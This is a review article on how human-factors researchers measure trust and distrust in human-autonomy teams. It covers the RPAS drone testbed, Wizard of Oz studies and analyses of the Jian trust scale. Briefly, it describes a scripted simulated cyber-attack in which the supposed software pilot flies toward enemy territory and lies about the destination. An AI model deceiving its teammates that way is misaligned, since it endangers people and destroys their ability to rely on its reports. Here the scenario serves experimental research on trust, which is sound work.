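# Measuring trust and distrust in human-autonomy teams while the task runs

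## What do trust, distrust and reliance mean in a human-autonomy team?

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system, with interdependent roles and a shared goal. Such teams work in defence, healthcare, logistics and aviation. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know how far the people in a team trust the machine, because people accept its errors when they trust it too much and discard its good work when they trust it too little. Trust also changes during a task. A questionnaire at the end records only the final level, so some researchers now try to measure trust and distrust during the task from messages, control actions or bodily signals.

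In a hypothetical but ordinary laboratory simulation, three teammates fly a drone and photograph targets on the ground. The pilot and the camera operator believe that the navigator is software. The navigator sends the wrong altitude limit for a target, so the pilot flies at a height that does not suit the camera settings, the photograph is useless, and the drone has to make a second pass. A few minutes later, the navigator sends the limit for the next target. The camera operator can use it to set up the camera at once, or she can ask the pilot to confirm it first. The simulator records which she does but not what she now thinks of the navigator, so researchers have to infer that.

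### Teammate or tool

Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, require a human-AI team to have a shared goal, a distinct role for each member, and some interdependence between the roles. "Human-AI team" is a newer name for much the same arrangement as a human-autonomy team. These criteria don't specify how much freedom the machine must have, but McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) do so in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. In their usage, automation takes over a task only when a person directs it to, while an autonomous machine has the ability and the freedom to decide and act on its own. People supervise automation but deal with an autonomous teammate more as a peer.

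An autopilot that holds whatever altitude the pilot sets is a tool, while a software pilot that chooses the altitude and replies to the camera operator's request for a lower one is a teammate, even if it flies worse than the autopilot.

The line between automation and autonomy is blurry. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes autonomy as a higher level of automation, which makes it a matter of degree, and McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which machines should be called autonomous. But a machine's freedom to make choices does matter for trust. An autopilot that drifts off its altitude has broken down, whereas a software teammate that sends a wrong altitude may have misread a message or weighed the options badly, or an intruder may have tampered with it, and the person reading the chat has to guess which.

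### The RPAS testbed and its hidden experimenter

The example uses a real simulation, the Cognitive Engineering Research on Team Tasks Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Synthetic Task Environment (RPAS testbed). Its designers modelled it on the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. In a keynote on the research, Cooke describes three operators who coordinate over headsets or text chat to photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route and, according to *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, supplies the speed and altitude restrictions for each waypoint. The pilot controls heading, airspeed and altitude. The camera operator, whom some papers call the photographer or payload operator, adjusts the camera, takes the photo and tells the others whether it is good.

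No team member can photograph a target alone, because the camera settings have to suit the altitude, the altitude has to stay within the navigator's restriction, and the team should not move on until the camera operator reports a good photograph. The team repeats the same cycle of messages for each target. A mission lasts at most 40 minutes, and in the experiment by McNeese and colleagues it had 11 or 12 targets.

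In many of these experiments, a hidden experimenter plays the autonomous teammate without the participants' knowledge. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. McNeese and colleagues paired 44 students as navigator and camera operator and told them that the pilot was a synthetic agent. The pilot was actually a trained experimenter in another room. The experimenter wrote in a restricted vocabulary close to that of a working software pilot from an earlier study, and the participants composed their messages from templates of permitted phrases.

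With this method, researchers can study a machine teammate without first building one. They can also give every team the same failure at a chosen time, rather than waiting for working software to fail, which might take a long time. McNeese and colleagues scripted misunderstandings by the pilot, faults in the shared information display, and a simulated cyber-attack. During the attack, in the last ten minutes of the final mission, the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied that this was the destination.

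A Wizard of Oz study, however, measures trust in a system that a person is simulating. The experimenter understands the task and makes mistakes on schedule. A working system makes unplanned mistakes, and the method cannot show how often they occur, whether users could learn to anticipate them, or where trust settles after months of use. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of a real aircraft that can fly autonomously or with a pilot. It uses several models of trust to interpret how trust varied over time in normal autonomous operation. These conditions are closer to real use, but they lack the planned failure that makes a laboratory result easy to interpret.

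### Two attitudes: trust and distrust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust in machines as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopted Lee and See's wording.

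That definition needs both uncertainty and vulnerability. The camera operator would have no need to trust the navigator if she could see the correct altitude limit for herself, and she would have no reason to care whether the limit was right if a wrong one did her no harm.

The 1995 definition describes trust as a willingness, which is closer to action than the attitude in Lee and See's definition. Suppose the camera operator thinks well of the navigator but will not proceed without a check, because this photograph matters more than the others. She is withholding trust under the 1995 definition, but under Lee and See's she may still trust the navigator and be holding back for another reason. Lee and See's definition is more useful for measurement because it separates what a person thinks from what she decides to do.

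Mayer and his co-authors named ability, benevolence and integrity as three grounds on which people judge whether to trust another party. Tielman and colleagues observe that many studies of automation have looked only at ability, meaning whether the system can do the job. They think this is too narrow because trust commonly includes a belief that the other party means to act in one's interest. Benevolence and integrity sound odd when applied to software, but McNeese and colleagues treat integrity as the policies that constrain an agent's actions, and benevolence as the fit between its aims and the team's goal.

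Trust also has a direction. In a team of two people and one machine there are four human attitudes to measure, since each person has a view of the machine and a view of the other person, and these views may differ. (Whether a machine can itself trust anyone is a separate question. Tielman and colleagues use the term "artificial trust" for an agent's internal estimate of its teammates, and report that some researchers reject the idea.) A single figure for "team trust" averages the four human attitudes, so it could stay level while the camera operator's trust in the navigator falls and their trust in the pilot rises.

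Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) define distrust as a combination of fear of another's conduct, a tendency to see sinister intentions behind it, and a desire to protect oneself from its effects. They too were writing about people. Sinister intentions fit the cyber-attack well enough but don't easily fit a navigator with a faulty database. The milder core of the definition, expecting harm or failure and wanting protection, applies more easily to machines.

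Tielman and colleagues point out that a person who lacks trust may simply be undecided rather than distrustful. A camera operator in her first five minutes has little reason to trust or distrust the navigator. After the wrong altitude limit, she may expect the next figure to make her miss a photograph, and start to guard against that. Researchers disagree about whether this distrust is a separate attitude or just the bottom of the trust scale.

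### Reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the navigator's figure, handing it a task, or leaving it to work without interference. Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree, although it is simpler to discuss it as all or nothing. For example, the camera operator might use the figure but also watch the altitude display.

Trust is one of several causes of reliance. In the framework that the National Academies committee takes from Lee and See, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to shape what a person intends, and workload and task demands then help determine what she does. The camera operator may distrust the new altitude limit and use it anyway, because the aircraft reaches the target in twenty seconds and there is no time to ask. Another operator may trust it and still check, because her training told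 her to. Anyone who inferred trust from a log of accepted and rejected messages would misjudge both operators. Tielman and colleagues list inferring attitudes from behaviour among the field's open challenges.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves trust. For a navigator, it depends largely on how often its altitude limits are right, and under what conditions. Tielman and colleagues add that some aspects of trustworthiness are hard to measure this way, such as fairness, and that benevolence may depend on who is trusting the system.

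Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If the navigator's limits are right nine times in ten, a camera operator who treats every limit as correct over-trusts it, and one who expects half of them to be wrong under-trusts it. Over-trust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on automation where it does not perform well enough, and under-trust can lead to disuse, in which they reject capabilities it does have. A falling trust score is therefore not necessarily bad. If the camera operator thought the navigator was infallible, losing some trust after the wrong altitude limit would bring her trust closer to the navigator's actual reliability.

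A Wizard of Oz study can test whether people calibrate to a scripted error rate, but not whether they would calibrate to a product. Good calibration does not guarantee good results, even with a working system. The National Academies committee cites research in which calibration made no difference because the person and the automation did well and badly on the same cases, so the person could not do better when the automation failed. The committee also accepts that a person may sensibly rely on a system that performs worse than she would, if this frees her attention for something more important.

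### Why timing matters, and what "real time" means

McNeese and colleagues gave participants a 25-question trust questionnaire after mission 4 and again after mission 10. They report that average trust in the synthetic pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale. The evidence for this fall is somewhat weak. They describe the change between sessions as significant in the text, but their table gives a p-value of 0.051, and the paper shows the scale running in opposite directions in two places.

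The two ratings were separated by one or two weeks and six missions, with up to four hours of flying, about 70 targets and scripted failures. The cyber-attack came in the last minutes before the final questionnaire. Trust may have declined slowly from mission 5 onwards, or it may have held steady until the pilot headed for enemy territory and lied about it. The researchers suggest that opinions from the first session carried over and compounded. Two ratings are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

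More frequent questionnaires would narrow the gap but not close it. The camera operator might, for example, rate her trust after every 40-minute mission. In one mission, the wrong altitude limit arrives in minute 8, a quick and helpful correction in minute 15, and a slow reply in minute 31. Her rating at the end blends all three with whatever she remembers best. If her trust dropped in minute 8 and recovered by minute 20, she may give the same rating as a colleague whose trust never changed.

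Real-time measures differ in how often they produce a value. Some produce one every second, or 2,400 in a full mission. Others produce one at each event, such as a message or a photograph. Others produce one every few minutes, which is roughly one per target in a mission with 11 or 12 targets. A measure needs enough time resolution to place a change before or after a particular event, but more frequent values are not always better. The camera operator's attitude probably does not change 2,400 times, and a per-second value calculated from the preceding five minutes of data will blur the moment of change however often it is updated.

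A method can score trust for every second of a mission without producing those scores during the mission. A researcher can record the mission and compute them the following week. Such scores can show which event damaged trust, but they come too late to help the camera operator during the flight, or a system meant to notice her over-trust and warn her before the next target. A live score has to be computed using only the data collected so far, and fast enough for someone to act on it. Papers on trust measurement sometimes use "real time" for fine-grained scores computed from recorded data, so a reader should check whether a method has produced scores during the task or only afterward.

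## Are trust and distrust two things or one?

Researchers can describe the camera operator's attitude to the navigator with one number at each moment if distrust is only the bottom of the trust scale. They need two numbers if distrust is a separate attitude, because her confidence that the navigator will help and her expectation that it will cause harm can then change independently.

Anyone designing a measure has to decide, at least provisionally, whether to treat trust and distrust as one thing or two. The most widely used trust questionnaire, the Jian scale, came with instructions to produce one score, but several later analyses of it recommend two. Their agreement counts for less than it seems to because they all depend on the same items, which have a weakness.

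### Two scales and four combinations

In research on working relationships, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argued that trust and distrust are two separate dimensions. They described trust as a confident positive expectation of the other party and distrust as a confident negative one, and gave each its own scale from low to high.

A camera operator can then have any of four combinations of trust and distrust. As a newcomer, she has low trust and low distrust. After the navigator sends thirty correct altitude limits in a row, she has high trust and low distrust, and sets the camera as soon as a figure arrives. If the navigator sends several wrong limits and then denies having sent them, she has low trust and high distrust, and asks the pilot to confirm everything. She could have both high trust and high distrust if the navigator's speed limits were always right but its altitude limits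 were often wrong over hills. She would use the speeds without checking them and treat the altitudes as probably wrong.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) apply the same scheme to a chatbot that writes good poems and gives inaccurate scientific references. A user who has seen it do both has evidence for trust and for distrust. The researchers expect such mixed evidence to be common with general-purpose AI, which does many jobs with uneven skill. They also point out that a single scale doesn't show whether a low score comes from bad experience or from no experience, and that a designer would respond differently to each.

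The emotions involved also suggest that trust and distrust are separate. Lewicki and his co-authors connected trust with hope, faith and confidence, and distrust with fear, scepticism and cynicism, and fear is more than a lack of hope. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had earlier argued that both attitudes make an uncertain situation easier to handle. A trusting person stops considering the bad outcomes and goes ahead, while a distrustful person concentrates on them and takes precautions. If Luhmann is right, a camera operator with little trust may hesitate, whereas one with strong distrust will do something, such as asking for confirmation or preparing a second camera setting. This difference would matter a good deal when inferring attitudes from a log of actions.

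### The reply from one dimension

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis (2007) treat distrust as the low end of trust, which fits their 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Someone completely unwilling to be vulnerable to the navigator will already check every figure and prepare for the worst. A separate attitude of distrust would seem to add nothing to her behaviour.

A defender of one dimension can also answer the case of the fourth position. The camera operator trusts the navigator about speed and distrusts it about altitude. If she rates her trust in it one task at a time, each rating fits on a single scale. Her attitudes look contradictory only because a general question covers several of the system's jobs at once. The same answer works for the chatbot with its poems and references, and for a person whose opinion goes back and forth during an hour.

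The undecided newcomer is harder to represent on a single scale. She presumably belongs somewhere in the middle, next to people who have seen the navigator succeed and fail equally often. A second number would separate her from them, but it could measure how sure she is of her opinion rather than distrust.

Clear cases of trust and distrust together are hard to find in public posts about AI. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, had five people label each of 2,690 Reddit posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. In one of their examples of "both", the poster praises ChatGPT's coherent, humanlike answers and warns that it makes errors where it lacks context. As in the example of poems and references, the person approves of one thing and is suspicious of another. Their list of reasons for distrust also fits poorly with their claim that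 distrust is qualitatively different from missing trust. Of its seven entries, all but deception have their own obvious counterpart in the trust list, such as unreliability and reliability, incompetence and competence, or opaqueness and transparency.

Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014) used a card-sorting task to test whether people hold trust and distrust at the same time. Participants could put a trust card and a distrust card in the same pile, whereas a single rating scale does not let them report both. Scharowski and colleagues list the study among the work that favours two dimensions. However, two attitudes can be separate even if they rarely occur together. Hunger and nausea, for example, are separate feelings that few people have at once. Nor does putting both cards in one pile necessarily show that trust and distrust are separate, because the participant may be thinking of different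 parts of the relationship.

Dimoka (2010) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to compare trust and distrust. Trust was associated with activity in brain areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust with activity in areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. Pessianzadeh and colleagues cite this as support for treating the two as distinct. The finding suggests that trust and distrust have different mechanisms, and so might respond to different events. They could still be measured on a single scale, because separate mechanisms can respond to one quantity, as the skin's separate nerve endings for warmth and cold both respond to temperature.

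### What the Jian scale asks

To build their questionnaire, Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) had participants rate how closely various words were related to trust or to distrust. Participants rated the words separately for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and machines. The trust and distrust ratings had a strong negative correlation, between −0.95 and −0.96, where −1 is a perfect negative linear relationship. The researchers concluded that trust and distrust lie on one dimension.

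That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the participants were judging what words mean. English speakers will agree that "love" and "hate" are opposites even if a person can feel both towards a brother.

The finished scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five concern distrust: that the system is deceptive, that it behaves in an underhanded manner, that its action will have a harmful outcome, that the person is wary of it, and that the person is suspicious of its intent, action or output. The other seven concern trust: that the person is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and that the system provides security, has integrity, and is dependable and reliable.

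To get one score, researchers reverse the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a 7 for "deceptive" becomes a 1, and then add up all twelve. Many divide by 12 to get back to a scale of 1 to 7. If T is a person's average on the trust items and D is her average on the distrust items before reversal, then

single score = [7T + 5(8 − D)] / 12.

Suppose one camera operator has no opinion yet and answers "not at all" to all twelve statements. Her trust items add up to 7 and her reversed distrust items to 35, so her total is 42. Another operator gives every trust item a 5, three distrust items a 7 and the other two a 6. Her trust items add up to 35 and her reversed distrust items to 7, so her total is also 42. The single score can't distinguish the operator with no opinion from the one who is close to alarmed. Data are needed to show whether real people answer like the second operator.

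### The factor analyses

Factor analysis examines which answers rise and fall together. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, the analysis attributes both answers to a hidden variable, called a factor. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify models in advance, such as one factor for all twelve items or two, and calculate how well each reproduces the pattern of answers. Most researchers who have analysed the Jian scale reverse-scored the distrust items first, so a correlation of 1 between the two factors would mean they are the same thing, and 0 would mean they are unrelated.

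Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) had 60 students do a monitoring task with an automated aid and fill in the Jian scale after each of three trials. They compared models with one factor, two unrelated factors, and two correlated factors, and the last fitted best. Sixty people is a very small sample for comparing such models. A common rule of thumb is twenty observations for each quantity a model estimates. With twelve items, the model with two correlated factors estimates about 25 quantities, which would require about 500 observations.

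Scharowski and colleagues recruited enough people, 1,485 US residents, for their preregistered experiment. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle. One of the systems behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad vehicle approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

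The one-factor model fitted badly. The researchers wanted CFI, an index of fit, to be at least 0.95, and it was 0.887 with one factor and 0.952 with two. They wanted RMSEA, an index of misfit, to be below 0.06. It fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, so by that standard the two-factor model fitted better but still not well.

Average trust and average distrust, without reverse-scoring the distrust items, had a correlation of −0.70. Correcting for the reliability of the two subscales brings this to about −0.77, so random error in people's answers explains only a little of the distance from −1. The −0.70 probably overstates how opposed trust and distrust are in any one situation, because the data combine people who saw good AI with people who saw bad AI, a difference designed to move trust and distrust in opposite directions. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation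 was only about −0.46, as estimated from the published means and standard deviations.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), a validation study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar structure by a weaker test. McGrath and colleagues gave people short written scenarios about AI products, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. An exploratory analysis of 270 people's answers produced two factors, although "I am wary of the system" belonged about equally to both. A confirmatory analysis with another 270 people compared only two versions of the two-factor model. The version with the wariness item under distrust fitted better (CFI = 0.96, RMSEA = 0.09) than the one with it under trust. They did not test a one-factor model, so this cannot show that two factors are better than one. They say that both factors might belong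 to a broader trust factor, and they continue to use a single total score. Their three-item short form has only trust items, so it can register distrust only as low trust.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, started from a wider pool of 72 items and surveyed people in China and the United States, 1,546 in an exploratory round and 1,426 in a confirmatory one. They ended with 22 items and four factors. One factor, which they named perceived risk, included four of the five Jian distrust items and "It is risky to interact with AI". The others were competence trust (the AI does its job well), affective trust (the AI feels like a friend), and benevolence and integrity.

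Perceived risk, which the distrust items measured, correlated with competence trust about as strongly (0.60) as affective trust did (0.59). If 0.60 is low enough to make distrust a separate attitude, then trust itself is at least two attitudes, and the choice between "one" and "two" looks rather artificial. The correlation of 0.27 between perceived risk and affective trust is better support for the two-dimension view, since it suggests that someone can be fond of an AI system and still think it deceptive.

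### The Army report

*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, combined six experiments in which participants identified targets in a simulated environment with an autonomous agent's help. These military tasks are closer to the camera operator's situation than watching a video is. The report analysed 503 completed Jian scales from 91 people and then, as a check, only the first questionnaire from each person. Both analyses gave two factors, which correlated at 0.56 in the full set and 0.69 in the smaller one.

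The 503 questionnaires are not independent, because 322 of them came from just 40 people in two of the six experiments. If one of those people always marks the distrust items low and the trust items near the middle, the analysis counts that habit many times. Wright and her co-authors made the smaller set to address this problem. That set should carry more weight, and in it the two factors are closer to being one.

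The report says that the two-factor model fits the data well in both sets, citing chi-square values of 197.2 for the full set (p < 0.001) and 67.6 for the smaller one (p = 0.010), each with 43 degrees of freedom. But these small p-values count against the model, because the chi-square test checks whether the model reproduces the data exactly, apart from chance. A rejection matters less in a large sample, where the test is very strict, but the smaller set has a sample size of only 91. Its RMSEA, calculated from the printed figures, is about 0.08, which is middling. The report also doesn't give the fit of a one-factor model for comparison.

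The data cleaning may also have made trust and distrust look more opposed than they were. Wright and colleagues removed any questionnaire with the same answer to all 12 items, and any in which at least three of the five distrust answers matched at least four of the seven trust answers. They regarded such answers as careless or contradictory, and many probably were. But the first rule would also remove the newcomer who answers "not at all" throughout, and the second could easily remove a person with high trust and high distrust. The rules therefore discard people whose existence is in dispute, and the true factor correlations may be lower than 0.56 and 0.69 as a result.

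### What the interaction tests

Wright and colleagues then tried to show that two subscales reveal something the single score misses. They used data from 20 participants who had each completed four trials with an agent that classified people in a simulation as threats or not. In trial 1 the agent gave no reasons, and in trial 2 it did. In trial 3 it also showed what it had inferred from the participant's corrections, and in trial 4 the participant had to fill in the missing reasons.

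With the single score, the difference between trials had a p-value of 0.051, which the report calls significant. With separate subscales, the report found a significant interaction between trial and subscale, and it presents this as a reason to treat trust and distrust separately. (The degrees of freedom that it prints for this test, 3 and 19, would actually put the p-value slightly above 0.05.)

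An interaction here means that the gap between average trust and average distrust changes from trial to trial. In the table below, the trust and distrust columns are means taken from the report, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Trial | Trust | Distrust | Trust minus distrust | Single score | Trust plus distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 2.42 | 2.25 | 5.05 | 7.09 |
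| 2 | 4.97 | 2.23 | 2.74 | 5.30 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 5.16 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 5.45 | 7.30 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 4.90 | 7.05 |

The interaction tests whether trust minus distrust changes. The single score is also essentially trust minus distrust, because reversing the distrust items and adding them to the trust items is the same as subtracting distrust and adding a constant. The two measures differ only in their weights, since seven items measure trust and five measure distrust. In the table, the single score closely follows the gap between trust and distrust, changing by about half as much each time. The interaction therefore repeats the single-score analysis with slightly different weights, so we would expect the results to be similar, as they are (p-values on either side of 0.05).

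It also cannot show whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, so that D always equalled 8 − T, a one-point fall in trust would bring a one-point rise in distrust, and the gap between them would shrink by two points. A single dimension could therefore produce a large interaction.

If distrust simply mirrors trust, the sum of the two stays constant. In the table, the sum changes by at most 0.25 points, while the gap changes by 1.07. The report's analysis also tests this through the main effect of trial, which is a change in the average of the two unreversed subscales, and it found no sign of one (F below 1). That result is better read as a failure to find distrust departing from the mirror image of trust, although Wright and colleagues read it as showing no effect of transparency on trust. With 20 participants, a small departure could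 easily go unnoticed, so the result doesn't establish that trust and distrust are one dimension.

Their remaining evidence is more useful because it brings in a third variable, how reliable participants judged the agent to be during each trial. The trust items correlated significantly with perceived reliability in all four trials, and the distrust items only in the first, as we would expect if trust and distrust were distinct. With 20 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so 0.46 would be significant and 0.42 would not, despite the small difference. Two of the seven trust items are also about whether the system is reliable and dependable, which made the trust subscale more likely to correlate with perceived reliability.

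### All the distrust items are unfavourable

Every distrust item on the Jian scale says something bad about the system, and every trust item except the one about familiarity says something good. This difference in wording alone can create a second factor. Some people tend to agree with any statement. Others give praise freely but avoid strong criticism, or don't notice that the statements switch from unfavourable to favourable after item 5. These habits can make answers within each group of items more alike for reasons unrelated to trust. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite questionnaires on usability and the look of websites where researchers traced a second factor to item wording. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot rule it out for their data.

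The item correlations in the Army report give the worry some support. Judging by content, "The system has integrity" should be nearly the opposite of "The system is deceptive" and less closely related to "The system is reliable", since an honest system can be bad at its job. In the data with one questionnaire per person, integrity correlated at 0.80 with reliability and 0.57 with the reversed deception item. In the full set, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.37. The favourable items grouped together even where their content differed. The two-dimension theory also predicts this grouping, because it can treat integrity as a reason for trust and deceit as a reason for distrust, so the grouping alone can't settle the question.

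Scharowski and colleagues answer the objection partly from theory. In the usability questionnaires, nobody had a reason to think that "easy to use" and "hard to use" were separate things, whereas there is a long-standing argument that trust and distrust are. They add that the structure of a psychological attitude is ultimately a theoretical matter, not a statistical one. This is a good reason to look for a distrust factor, but it gives less reason to believe that the factor found in this questionnaire is distrust, because a habit of answering would produce the same factor.

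Their other answer uses the positive and negative emotions that participants rated after each video. Positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotion correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. The two correlations for each emotion differ in size, as the two-dimension view requires. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, they would be equal in size with opposite signs.

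The emotion data could also come from a single attitude if some people choose high numbers on every scale, which pushes all four correlations in the positive direction. If the correlations for positive emotion would otherwise be 0.29 and −0.29, adding 0.12 to each gives 0.41 and −0.17. If those for negative emotion would otherwise be 0.39 and −0.39, adding 0.07 to each gives 0.46 and −0.32. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the emotion data fit this explanation as well as they fit two attitudes.

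To test whether items group by content or by wording, a questionnaire could include unfavourable statements about missing trust, such as "The system is unreliable", and favourable statements about missing distrust, such as "I feel no need to guard against the system". Items would be grouping by content if "unreliable" grouped with "reliable", and by wording if it grouped with "deceptive". The Jian scale has no such items, so analysing it again with more people will not distinguish the two explanations.

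### What would settle it

More convincing evidence would be a cause that changes only one of the two attitudes, or a consequence that follows from only one. An experimenter could arrange two events in the RPAS testbed. In the first, the navigator answers some requests for an altitude limit with "no data". This makes it less helpful but not a threat, so trust should fall and distrust should hardly change. In the second, the navigator's limits stay correct, but the camera operator learns that an intruder had access to it the day before. She has a new reason to protect herself but has seen no drop in performance, so her distrust should rise and her trust should hardly change.

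If trust and distrust are one dimension, the ratio between their changes should be the same for both events, as long as answers don't bunch at the ends of the scale. The changes needn't be equal, because the two subscales might differ in sensitivity, with distrust always moving 0.8 points, for example, for each point of trust. If the missing data moved mainly trust and the intruder mainly distrust, that would be evidence against a single dimension.

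Scharowski and colleagues, whose study offers the best factor-analytic evidence for two dimensions, also published the numbers for a rough version of this test, although they did not use them that way. Average trust was 2.57 points lower for the bad chatbot than for the good one, and average distrust was 2.50 points higher. For the automated vehicle, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05. The two failures were very different, one silly and one dangerous, but each moved trust and distrust by almost identical amounts in opposite directions. This is the result we would expect if trust and distrust were one dimension. Two dimensions could also produce it, since a system that fails so blatantly gives people grounds for both low trust and high distrust, but we would have no reason to expect the amounts to match.

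To test whether trust and distrust have different consequences, researchers could check whether distrust predicts precautions, such as requests for confirmation, among people with the same level of trust. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that future work study how the two relate to reliance. Some relevant results come from outside human-autonomy teams. Scharowski and colleagues cite research in which different features of websites contributed to trust and to distrust, and Wright and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript reporting that the two attitudes predict different outcomes in teams of people.

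There is very little research on this question in human-autonomy teams themselves. A 2023 master's thesis at Clemson University set out to study the effects of both attitudes in such teams because earlier research on these teams had not distinguished them. Its findings were inconclusive. It also discussed how later studies might measure both attitudes by asking people and by unobtrusive means, which would at least avoid depending on the wording of a single questionnaire.

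In the meantime, researchers who use the Jian scale lose nothing by reporting the trust and distrust averages separately, as both Scharowski's and Wright's groups recommend. Readers who want a single score can calculate it from the two averages, which they couldn't recover if only the single score were published.

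## What can questionnaires capture while a task is running?

Averages for trust and distrust, however a researcher scores them, describe a person at the moment she fills in the form. Researchers can take measurements closer to events by asking more often, but the camera operator has to take her attention off the aircraft to answer. Shorter questions distract her for less time but provide less information.

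### Four schedules for one mission

Suppose someone could read the camera operator's trust in the navigator directly, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is 80 when a 40-minute mission begins. At minute 12, a wrong altitude limit spoils a photograph and her trust drops to 40. The navigator makes no more mistakes, and her trust climbs steadily, reaching 80 again at minute 30. The table shows what four questionnaire schedules would record if she always reported her trust at that moment honestly.

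| Way of asking | Minutes at which she answers | Answers | What a researcher could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale before and after | 0, 40 | 80, 80 | Her trust did not change |
| Short scale between ten-minute trials | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 80, 58, 80, 80 | It fell by at least 22 between minutes 10 and 20, and recovered by minute 30 |
| Single question in a pause every five minutes | 5, 10, 15 and so on | 80, 80, 47, 58, 69, 80, 80, 80 | It fell by at least 33 between minutes 10 and 15, then recovered gradually |
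| Continuous rating, renewed every 30 seconds | 80 answers in all | 80 up to the fall, 41 at minute 12.5, then a slow rise | It fell by about 39 around minute 12, then recovered gradually |

The before-and-after schedule doesn't interrupt the flight and leaves room for a long questionnaire, but it misses any change that reverses before the end. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two questionnaires after people had worked with a robot. Both had high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 and 0.95, where values near 1 mean that a person's answers to the different items agree). That consistency doesn't show whether a questionnaire given afterward can detect changes during the task, and the paper warns that both may be insensitive to trust from moment to moment.

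A scale given between trials can measure trust only once per trial. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants filled in a 14-item scale at five points in the experiment, for a total of 70 answers each. This method doesn't interrupt the trials, but it requires dividing the work into trials. An RPAS mission is one continuous flight, so the ten-minute schedule in the table would mean stopping it three times, and each stop would give the camera operator time to rest and reconsider.

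Researchers who want to keep the breaks short can use the three-item short form of the Jian scale instead of dropping or rewording items themselves. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which reviews how researchers have used the scale, cautions that changing the components of a validated survey can easily invalidate it.

### One question at a time

A single question takes a few seconds, so researchers can ask it after every decision. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, did this with 75 people doing a memory test. Each participant looked at 150 pictures and then went through 40 trials, each showing one of those pictures and a similar new one. The participant chose the picture they remembered, saw which one a software aid recommended, chose again, and learned whether the final choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the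 aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

The researchers subtracted each rating from the next to get 39 changes per person. The aid's failures changed the ratings more than its successes did. Earlier work had found the same with fewer failures. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials and rated their trust after each. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply on the two trials when it failed.

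The ratings also depended on more than the aid's performance. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong too. A correct one raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. In the drone task, a wrong altitude limit would therefore lower trust in the navigator more if it spoiled the photograph than if the pilot caught the error in time, even though the navigator made the same mistake in both cases.

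We can't tell from the ratings alone whether this is a fault in the question. People may really trust an aid less after a bad result, in which case the rating accurately records a biased attitude. But participants gave each rating just after reading "CORRECT" or "WRONG" on the screen, so some of the change could be annoyance that would fade within a minute.

Most work does not divide into 40 separate decisions. For longer simulations, *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes a pop-up question that pauses the simulation. Pausing is hard outside a laboratory. Operators cannot pause a real aircraft, and the paper notes that a survey during a rescue would take up time needed for the victims. A pause also disrupts a team more than it disrupts one person using an aid. If the simulation stops so that the camera operator can rate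 the navigator, it also stops for the pilot, who may be in the middle of a turn.

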